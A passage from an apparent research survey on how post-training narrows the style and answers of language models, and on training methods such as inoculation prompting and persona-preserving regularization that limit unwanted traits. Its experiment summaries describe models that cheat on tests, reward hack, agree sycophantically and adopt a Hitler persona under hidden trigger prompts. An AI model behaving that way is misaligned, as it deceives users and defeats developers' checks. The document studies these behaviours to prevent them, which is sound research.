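The unevenness figure is the standard deviation of the jumps in meaning between consecutive sentences, divided by their average size. The final model's jumps were slightly larger on average than the authors', but more uniform in size. An author may stay with one image for a paragraph and then skip ahead ten years, while the model moves on at a steadier pace.

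The base model matched the authors no better on emotion or variety of style. Its writing was melodramatic, and its style varied about six times as much as theirs. Training overcorrected both faults, leaving the final model less emotional and less varied than the authors. Li and colleagues argue against seeing this as good editing, which also cuts excess emotion and imposes consistency, because the final model departed most from stories in *The New Yorker*, which has professional editors.

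The difference between kinds of fiction almost disappeared. In the human stories, the share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between the most and least emotional collections, compared with 3.3 points in the final model's continuations. A statistical distance between the collections' styles, which is zero when two distributions match, fell from as much as 0.61 to at most 0.01. The model largely failed to keep to the author's register, even though it was given at least 40% of each story before continuing it.

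Comparing one model with hundreds of authors could make any model look uniform, so the team also measured how much five continuations of the same opening differed in style. This variance fell to 83% of the base model's after SFT and to about 40% after DPO. Preference training caused most of the loss here, as it did for Instruct in several of Karouzos and colleagues' tasks, so Think's large loss during SFT doesn't show that preference training is harmless in general. The effect of SFT is harder to isolate than that of DPO because the step from the base model to SFT also changed the input from raw text to a chat prompt.

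Li and colleagues ran a simpler comparison of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models before and after post-training. In all three families, post-training reduced emotional content and made topic changes more even, but its effect on variety of style was less consistent. The team didn't ask readers whether the models' stories felt flat and makes no claim about quality.

### The same answer from different models

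Switching from a repetitive assistant to another helps only if the two differ. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, put some 26,000 open-ended requests to language models. Parikh (2026) reports in *The One-Word Census* that the study found that models repeat themselves and resemble one another even more strongly, and that judge and reward models favor the most common answers. This preference would link convergence directly to scoring, because rewarding the usual answer would push every model toward it.

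The measure of similarity in that study is disputed. According to Parikh, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers exceeded the study's embedding threshold for similarity, although some of the effect survived a stricter test. An embedding can rate two answers as similar just because they are about the same subject.

Parikh avoided embeddings by asking for single words. In a census of 105 models, he gave each model 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. *Oak* made up 95% of the answers about trees, and in 28 categories one word accounted for at least 80% of the answers. When the models could pick any word, 46% of their answers were *serendipity*.

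Each model's score is the average surprisal of its answers, measured in bits against the answers of all the other models:

surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that match)

An answer scores 1 bit if it makes up half of the others' answers and 2 bits if it makes up a quarter. A small correction keeps the score finite for answers nobody else gave. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's lightly tuned Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30.

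*Oak* was also people's most common first answer, but they gave it much less often than the models did. Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with the first answers people gave in an earlier psychological study. On average, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. For *oak*, the figures were 95% and 31%. The models' answers were more concentrated than the people's in 18 of the 20 categories. The people were American undergraduates around 2004, and a broader population would probably have widened the gap. The comparison is only approximate, because the people listed as many examples as they could while the models gave a single word.

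Shared evaluations are one possible cause of this convergence, and results from open models suggest that pre-training may be another. In OLMo 3.1 32B, surprisal against the 105 models fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after SFT, then only to 2.15 by the end of training. But when Parikh compared the probabilities of the most popular answers directly, the base model already ranked the overall favorite first in 68% of categories, the same share as after SFT. Much of the agreement was apparently present after pre-training, and SFT made the model give the popular answers more consistently. Some of the drop in surprisal also reflects the model learning to answer the question at all.

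*Serendipity* followed a different pattern. The base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but the SFT model, trained by imitation, chose it 14% of the time. The later stages, which used preference training and rewards, reduced this to 7% and then 2%.

Scores fell over successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen as their answers became more conventional. Claude models followed the same trend until the fifth generation, when some moved away from the common answers, with Sonnet 5.5 reaching 1.98 bits. Others, such as Opus 5.5 at 1.35 bits, stayed close to them. Asking for an unusual answer may still produce a common one. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were *durian* and 34% were *rambutan*.

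The census measures which word a model chooses, but not the model's tone. Two assistants that both choose "oak" could still write condolence notes in very different tones.

### Defaults that change with the setting

*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) shows that a model's default behavior depends on the format of the answer, whereas all the studies above describe each model as having a single default. The study repeated an earlier, smaller version of the census but asked for the word in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. The share of answers that were *serendipity* rose from 41% to 64%, and average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits.

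Parikh then took 144 cases in which a model regularly gave an answer other than the most popular one, and sampled each 20 times in chat and 20 times in JSON. Asking for JSON significantly changed the answers in 53% of the cases, often toward the most popular one. It could also produce a new habit, as with Claude Fable 5, which never named cerulean as a color in chat but named it every time in JSON.

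XML, another common data format, reduced variety about as much as JSON did, but two other formats had no reliable effect overall. Asking for the answer in square brackets made the models' answers slightly more varied. Parikh suspects that the narrowing comes mainly from training models to use software tools, which often requires JSON. If so, a model can learn narrower defaults for one setting without fully losing its wider range in another.

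Preferences can change in the same way. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose one country from each pair, for example the one with better "vibes" or the more democratic one. The models made each choice with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of settings, 300 comparisons in all. The choices differed significantly in 37% of comparisons, against about 5% expected by chance.

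Some shifts were common to all five models. Relative to its own average, each model favored richer countries of the Global North more when it had no stated task and favored the Global South more when writing a video script. A test with bare questions would therefore have given a biased picture of how these models choose in use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least sensitive, with 15.

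These results are evidence against the idea that post-training leaves a model with one fixed manner or set of opinions. They are consistent with the measurements of lost variety, because a model can change its answer between settings while giving nearly the same answer every time within each one. It would be welcome for a model to change its tone between a school essay and a Reddit post, but harder to defend if it also changed its judgment about which country is more democratic.

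### Which evaluation did it?

The main gap in this research is that the studies rarely isolate a single evaluation as the cause. Most compare whole stages of training, each of which mixes many datasets, or released models that differ in almost every way. Li and colleagues list several explanations that fit their results equally well, including raters who prefer conventional stories, instruction data full of practical prose, and rewards for checkable answers.

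The RL-Zero models come closest to a test that changes only the reward, because they start from the same base model and differ in what their rewards cover. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the first model rewarded for code kept 88% of the base model's variety, while the one rewarded for following format instructions kept 99%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that more specific rewards reduce variety more. But the prompts also differed, so the effect can't be attributed to the rewards alone.

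The averages also hide opposite changes. For the model rewarded for following instructions, embedding diversity doubled on a test of predicting what programs will output (from 0.24 to 0.49) but fell by 45% on a general set of everyday requests (from 0.32 to 0.18). The model rewarded for code showed almost the same fall on those requests, but a later version with more training on code rewards showed hardly any. The effective number of different answers to those requests barely changed in any of these models. Because there was only one training run per reward and the two measures disagree, there is too little evidence to conclude that the code reward made unrelated answers less varied.

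## Trials of remedies: rewards tied to a context and objectives that keep several styles

A developer can try to prevent narrowing without knowing which evaluation would cause it. The methods below mostly keep the flawed reward or data and change what the model learns from it, whereas some earlier remedies repair the rubric, filter the data, train only the later layers or add recognition questions. Several of the methods try to tie a trait to its context so that, for example, the model gives exhaustive answers only to medical questions. Two others change the training objective so that the model keeps a mix of styles or positions.

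None of these studies rewards a tone in one context and then measures the model's register in another. Most of their evidence on style comes from imitation training and involves traits that are easy to count, such as capital letters or mentions of goblins.

### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting is a method for training on answers that contain an unwanted trait. The developer adds an instruction requesting that trait to the training prompts, trains as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two teams arrived at this idea separately in 2025 and agreed on the name.

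Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to short mathematics questions, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and then gave it ordinary chat requests. After normal training, the model used both Spanish and capitals. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English, still often in capitals. With an instruction to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The training answers were the same each time, so the instruction determined which trait became a default.

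The proposed explanation is that training changes a model most when the model gives the examples a low probability. In the simplest case, the push that one example gives to the log-odds of a trait equals 1 minus the trait's current probability. If a model writes in Spanish 5% of the time, the push from a Spanish example is 0.95. If an instruction has already raised that probability to 95%, the push is only 0.05, so the model's general tendency to write in Spanish changes little.

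Two of the team's experiments fit this account. In the first, they trained a Qwen model to write in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training. In the second, which used insecure code, instructions that described the bad behavior prevented most of the broad misalignment, while a very similar instruction that didn't mention the behavior did not.

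Inoculation can also weaken a trait that the developer wants. The instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capital letters, but this didn't happen in Qwen.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on sycophancy. They trained a small Gemma model on the arithmetic examples that Zhao and colleagues later used, in which the user is always right. Most instructions telling the model that the user was correct made it less likely to confirm wrong answers after training. But the wording mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, and changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

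Instructions to praise the user mostly failed to reduce false agreement, but they reduced how much the trained model praised people. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing tone, and it suggests that a developer has to name the right trait, because an instruction aimed at gushing language can leave false agreement in place.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing an instruction by trying several on the untrained model and keeping the one that brings out the trait most strongly. In four of the five cases they tested, this strength correlated with the later benefit at 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions brought out the trait, so the check didn't help. Early experiments suggested that inoculation may weaken as training goes on. In two of six models, inoculation made the model more willing to produce the unwanted behavior on request. That is a problem if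 the behavior is cheating, but a model should give an exhaustive answer when a user asks for one.

Both teams tested only supervised fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement learning's effect on the method among its known drawbacks. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training answers, so an instruction asking for the trait makes it try the trait more often, and the reward has more chances to reinforce it. The paper also cites a more encouraging result from Anthropic's production training, where inoculation reduced the broad misalignment that followed reward hacking, by 75% to 90%. That figure measures how far misalignment spread, and a model could still keep cheating on its training tasks.

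### How the trait comes back

Inoculation mostly makes a trait conditional rather than erasing it, and the condition can be much broader than the developer intended. *Conditional misalignment* describes models trained on examples that matched details of Hitler's biography. When asked their name in the format of those examples, the models claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten made the claim at most 1% of the time, but with the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never made the claim and others made it 90% of the time, although they differed only in their random training seed.

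A more specific instruction, to give an answer that a well-known twentieth-century person might have given, worked better. With it, the persona disappeared in every run and returned only under very similar prompts. Two instructions are too few to show that specific wording is generally safer.

The persona also seems to leak less when a model learns from answers it wrote itself, as it does in reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions about 12% of the time if it had learned from its own false answers, and about 22% if it had learned from another model's. When it had learned from its own, prompts that were harmless or had the opposite meaning no longer brought out any misalignment. Training on self-written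 answers also helped a DeepSeek model but not a Qwen model, so it isn't a dependable fix.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* includes a test on style, in which researchers inoculated two Qwen models against capital letters and then tried system prompts that asked for capitals, discouraged them, or called for a formal speech or an announcement. The link with internal activity described earlier also held for capitals, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, but text similarity was not a useful predictor (−0.24 and −0.19). Developers can measure this internal activity before the model generates any text, which could help them find leaks.

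Inventing a new token doesn't solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied bad advice to a made-up token that stood for a kind of quarantine. Ordinary English synonyms for the token often brought out misaligned behavior, and so did negating the prompt, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

Some of this matters less for a style. If exhaustive answers return when a user asks for thoroughness, the method has worked. They are harmful when they return under a prompt unrelated to thoroughness, such as a request for a condolence note that adds "please be careful with this one".

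### Adding ordinary examples

An older approach is to mix in examples of good behavior from other contexts. In another experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, 20% of the training recipes were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mix gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The model had linked the behavior to a subject, as a developer would want it to link thoroughness to medical questions, but the link extended beyond fish recipes to other subjects related to the sea.

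In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) combined ordinary examples with inoculation, a method they call stratified inoculation prompting. It suits data in which nearly every example has both a wanted and an unwanted trait, so deleting the flawed examples would leave very little. The developer finds a small set of clean examples, repeats them until they make up a quarter of the training, and pairs them with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. All the other examples get the inoculation prompt.

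The team tested this on six combinations of model and traits, with three training runs for each. The unwanted traits were capital letters, poetic style, sycophancy and different kinds of harmful advice. The clean set was 5% of the data. In all six cases, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than after ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so some of the benefit came from varying the prompts.

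When the researchers paired the clean examples with a single prompt, roughly "You are a helpful assistant", poetic style leaked more than under ordinary inoculation. It leaked less with varied prompts than with the single one. A possible explanation is that a model trained with a single prompt learns to associate plain prose with that prompt.

The method depends on having examples that are reliably clean. The unwanted trait leaked much more when flawed examples were mistakenly included in the clean set, while inoculating a clean example by mistake did little harm, so a developer who is unsure about an example should inoculate it. Even with an accurate clean set, the trait leaked more on average than after training on a full set of clean data, so rewriting the whole dataset is still better when a developer can do it.

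Riché and colleagues replaced the instruction with extra weights. They first trained an adapter, a small removable set of weights, to produce only the unwanted trait. They attached it to the model and kept it frozen while they trained a second adapter on the flawed data, then removed the first. Because the frozen adapter already supplied the trait, training put less pressure on the second to learn it. This also works for traits that no instruction can bring out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it.

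Across nine setups, the basic version strongly suppressed unwanted traits and produced fewer surprising triggers than inoculation prompting, but the model kept less of what the developer wanted it to learn. Variants that kept more of the wanted trait suppressed the unwanted one less. The results were too uncertain to show how much better the adapters were than the alternatives. Each adapter also needs its own training data.

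### Telling the model who is judging

Inoculation describes the unwanted behavior in the prompt, whereas *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluator. Each training example carries a label describing the kind of judge its answer is meant to satisfy. When the model is deployed, the developer supplies a label for a better judge than any in training and relies on the model to work out what that judge would want.

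Harris and colleagues tested this on political writing. They collected answers written from four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and fine-tuned three sets of Llama-3.1-8B models on them. One set was trained with the correct label on each answer, one with no labels, and one with random labels. All the training answers were slanted, but they then told the models to write for an unbiased judge and scored them on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of political prompts.

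The models trained with correct labels scored 64.8% for even-handedness, against 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with random ones. The random-label control shows that the benefit came from matching labels to answers, not from extra text in the prompt. Correct labels also made hedging more equal between the two sides and lowered the refusal rate from 3.8% to 0.5%.

But the original model, which had never seen the slanted data, scored 82.0% under the same instruction. Training without labels had lowered the score by about 32 points, and correct labels recovered 15 of them. Leaving the slanted data out is better when a developer has that choice. The labels are for cases where all the available feedback is flawed, and even then the gain may be somewhat smaller than measured, because one Claude model wrote the training answers and a related one judged the results.

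The second experiment used rewards. A Qwen model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. The simulated judge had a suggestibility, s, between 0.5 and 1.5. When the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing earned s points. When the user was right, agreeing earned 1 or s, whichever was larger, and disagreeing earned nothing. In the labeled condition, the prompt included the judge's suggestibility.

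If every value of s is equally likely, a model without labels gains nothing by being honest, because agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as correcting it. With labels, the best policy is to correct the user when s is below 1 and agree when it is above 1. Harris and colleagues then tested the models with a label of 0%, which means the judge can't be swayed.

The labeled models wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time on average, against 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. In six of the nine training runs, the models learned to use the labels well, but in the other three they stayed about as sycophantic as the original model. The 0% label was new to the models, but about half of the judges in training had rewarded honesty. This test therefore required less generalization than the political one, whose training data contained no balanced answers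 to imitate.

In both experiments the label roughly described the fault, either a political slant or a tendency to agree too readily. A developer with a medical rubric could truthfully label each example "scored for completeness by a checklist". It is an open question whether a model could infer from this label that checklist scoring gives too much credit for length, and write differently for a grieving neighbor.

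### Penalizing changes to the default

Zhao and colleagues tried a method that doesn't name the trait at all. They call it persona-preserving regularization. While the model learns a behavior under one prompt, a penalty discourages any change in how it answers under another, in this case with no system prompt. For fine-tuning on examples, the quantity that training minimizes is:

loss = task loss under the training prompt + KL(original model ‖ new model) under the default prompt

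An ordinary KL penalty compares the two models under the training prompt, so it discourages the behavior the developer is trying to teach. This penalty does not apply under that prompt. In the two-number model from the theory discussion, this kind of penalty keeps the general number low.

The results support this. Zhao and colleagues trained two models under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt under which habits normally spread widely. Each cell in the table gives the percentage rate under that prompt, followed by the average rate under other prompts.

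| Model and behavior | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0 / 39.4 | 61.0 / 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, cheating on tests | 69.0 / 69.5 | 74.2 / 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1 / 50.5 | 64.0 / 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cheating on tests | 87.9 / 87.1 | 86.7 / 24.5 |

The penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, yet it also reduced mentions under many prompts not used in training. Mixing the original model's default answers into the training data worked about as well and took less compute.

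In reinforcement learning on coding problems, the penalty kept cheating at or below 0.2% under every prompt and preserved most of the accuracy gain. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating but left accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. With inoculation, the model still cheated in 23% to 45% of answers.

That result has a drawback for anyone who wants a trait to appear in only one context. When the model was trained with rewards, the cheating disappeared under the training prompt too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty keeps the model from producing the behavior often enough for the reward to reinforce it. If the behavior were medical thoroughness, the same penalty might keep the model from becoming thorough in any context.

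Riché and colleagues found that a rather similar penalty, applied to ordinary requests, did worst of all the methods they compared. The two findings are compatible because Zhao and colleagues wanted to confine a behavior to its prompt, while Riché and colleagues wanted one trait to spread and another not to. A penalty on every change to the default limits the spread of both traits. A developer who wants honesty learned from medical questions to carry over to other subjects, as it did in OpenAI's experiment, would also lose some of that benefit.

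The penalty also needs a context the model can tell apart from the default. If the medical training uses no system prompt, the reward and the penalty pull the same answers in opposite directions, unless the developer computes the penalty only on requests unrelated to medicine. The penalty also preserves whatever the original model did, including any bad habits.

### Choosing the mix in advance

To preserve variety, Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each position on a question of value should appear. They extend the standard objective with a penalty that grows as the model's mix of positions moves away from that target. They studied positions rather than registers, but the mathematics would be the same.

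The optimal share of each position is then a compromise between two others:

new share ∝ (share under reward alone)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α, where α = β ÷ (β + η)

Here β is again the strength of the push toward reward, and a smaller η (eta) holds the model more closely to the target. In the earlier example, a judge's slight preference for clinical notes made them 148 times as likely as warm ones at β = 50. Suppose the developer sets a target of half clinical and half warm notes. With η = 50, α is 0.5, so the odds fall to the square root of 148, and about 92% of the notes are clinical. With η = 1, about 52% are clinical, and that share never passes 53%, however large β becomes. Under the standard objective, it approaches 100% as β grows.

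The extra penalty changes only how often each position appears. Within each position, the model still favors the highest-scoring answers. Half of the condolence notes could therefore be warm, as planned, yet every warm one could begin with the same sentence.

In the practical version, stance-distribution matching, the model writes eight answers to each of eight prompts during training. A judge model identifies the prompts that bear on the chosen question of value and rates each answer to them from 1 to 7, according to which side it takes. The method tracks recent ratings and adds a bonus equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of the rating's target share to its recent share. If a rating should make up 25% of answers but has lately made up 5%, the bonus is about 1.6. If it has made up 50%, the bonus is about −0.7.

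Dierking and colleagues ran two trials on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Each trial rewarded answers on one side of one cultural dimension and set a target for a different dimension. Both targets split answers evenly between the two sides, with none in the neutral middle.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target for attitudes to hierarchy | 25% | 17% | 8% | 0% | 8% | 17% | 25% |
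| Target for individualism | 10% | 25% | 15% | 0% | 15% | 25% | 10% |

The distance from the target, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 0.58 to 0.24 for hierarchy and from 1.12 to 0.67 for individualism. On hierarchy, the model's answers were mostly on one side at first and on both sides by the end. On individualism, the improvement came mainly from a drop in neutral answers from 24% to 14%. Many of the individualism questions also involved the dimension that the reward was pushing in one direction, so the two goals partly conflicted.

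The rewarded dimensions had no target, and the model's default narrowed there as usual. In the first trial, the probability it gave to the rewarded side rose from 43% at the first saved copy to 97%. The method therefore protects only the variety that a developer thinks to specify. Dierking and colleagues report no run with the same reward but no target, so it is hard to tell how far the protected answers would have moved without one.

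The target applies to all the relevant prompts together, not to each one. A model could meet it by always taking one side on some questions and always the other side on the rest. For register, this might be welcome if the model wrote formally to a bank and warmly to a widow, but the overall shares would be the same if it did the reverse. The team did not test whether matching a target preserves steerability and leaves that to future work.

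### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues have a simpler proposal that doesn't involve deciding which styles to keep. The usual KL penalty does two jobs at once. It rewards variety, measured by the entropy of the model's answers, and it discourages answers that the base model would rarely give, measured by a cross-entropy. Soft preference learning gives each job its own weight:

average reward + a × entropy − b × cross-entropy with the base model

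If a and b are equal, this is the standard objective. Raising a alone increases variety without tying the model more tightly to the base model. For two answers, the best odds are:

(odds under the base model)^(b/a) × (odds that raters prefer one to the other)^(1/a)

Suppose 52% of raters prefer one of two synonyms and the base model uses both equally often. With a and b both at 0.1, the trained model uses the preferred synonym 69% of the time. Doubling a to 0.2 lowers this to 60%. Raising a has less effect when the majority is larger, and an answer that 80% of raters prefer still gets 99.9% of the probability at a = 0.2. Raising a also flattens the base model's probabilities, so that odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 when a is twice b.

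Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared their method, soft preference learning, with the usual way of getting more variety, which is to train with DPO and then raise the sampling temperature. They judged the trade-off between quality and variety using nine pairs of measures. Soft preference learning offered a better trade-off than raising the temperature on all nine pairs, and it beat every sampling method they tried on six of them.

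In stories about a doctor, the ordinary DPO model often gave the doctor the same name. At a temperature of 1.4, the names varied more, but some stories broke down into nonsense. Temperature changes the odds of each token separately, so one unlikely token can make the rest of a sentence incoherent. The new objective adjusts the odds of whole answers, and the model trained with it wrote similarly varied stories that remained readable.

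Increasing variety by raising *a* still lowered quality, and ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. More variety helped on hard problems when the model could try many times. On the hardest grade-school problems, the new method needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved in 128. Someone who wants a single condolence note gets one attempt, so a more varied model helps them only if its less likely notes are also good.

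The method also makes errors such as a wrong dose more likely, so a developer would probably want a higher value of a for letters and stories than for medical questions. Slocum and colleagues used one setting for all prompts in each run.

### What each method asks of a developer

The methods differ most in what a developer has to know before training starts.

| Method | Must the developer know the unwanted trait? | What else it needs |
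|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | An instruction that brings out the trait |
| Stratified inoculation | Yes | The same, plus some reliably clean examples |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | Partly, to describe the judge's faults | An accurate label on every example |
| Persona-preserving regularization | No | A distinct training context and a default worth keeping |
| Stance-distribution matching | No, but it must choose what should vary | A scale, a judge model and a target mix |
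| Soft preference learning | No | A weight for variety |

Inoculation would have done little against the goblins at first, because nobody at OpenAI expected them. It could help with the next model, once the developer has seen the habit and can describe it. A tone such as unrequested comfort is harder to describe, and wording that is only nearly right may not work, since "Respond as if" failed where "Behave as if" succeeded. Persona-preserving regularization looks more promising for habits that nobody has noticed yet, provided the developer trusts the model's existing default.

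Choosing a target mix is a different problem because it requires judging what people should receive. An even split between two defensible political positions has an obvious appeal, but it is much less clear what share of condolence notes should be formal, and applying a fixed share is worse than paying attention to who is asking. I would use a target only when the request doesn't indicate what kind of response would suit the person.

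The two-copy test proposed earlier for the condolence note could also test whether a remedy works on register. A researcher would reward both copies of Qwen3-4B for complete medical answers under a medical system prompt, but train only one with Zhao and colleagues' penalty, and then ask both for the note. The researcher should also ask each copy about chest pain under the medical prompt, since the penalty would fail as a remedy if it kept the notes short by making the model less thorough about symptoms.
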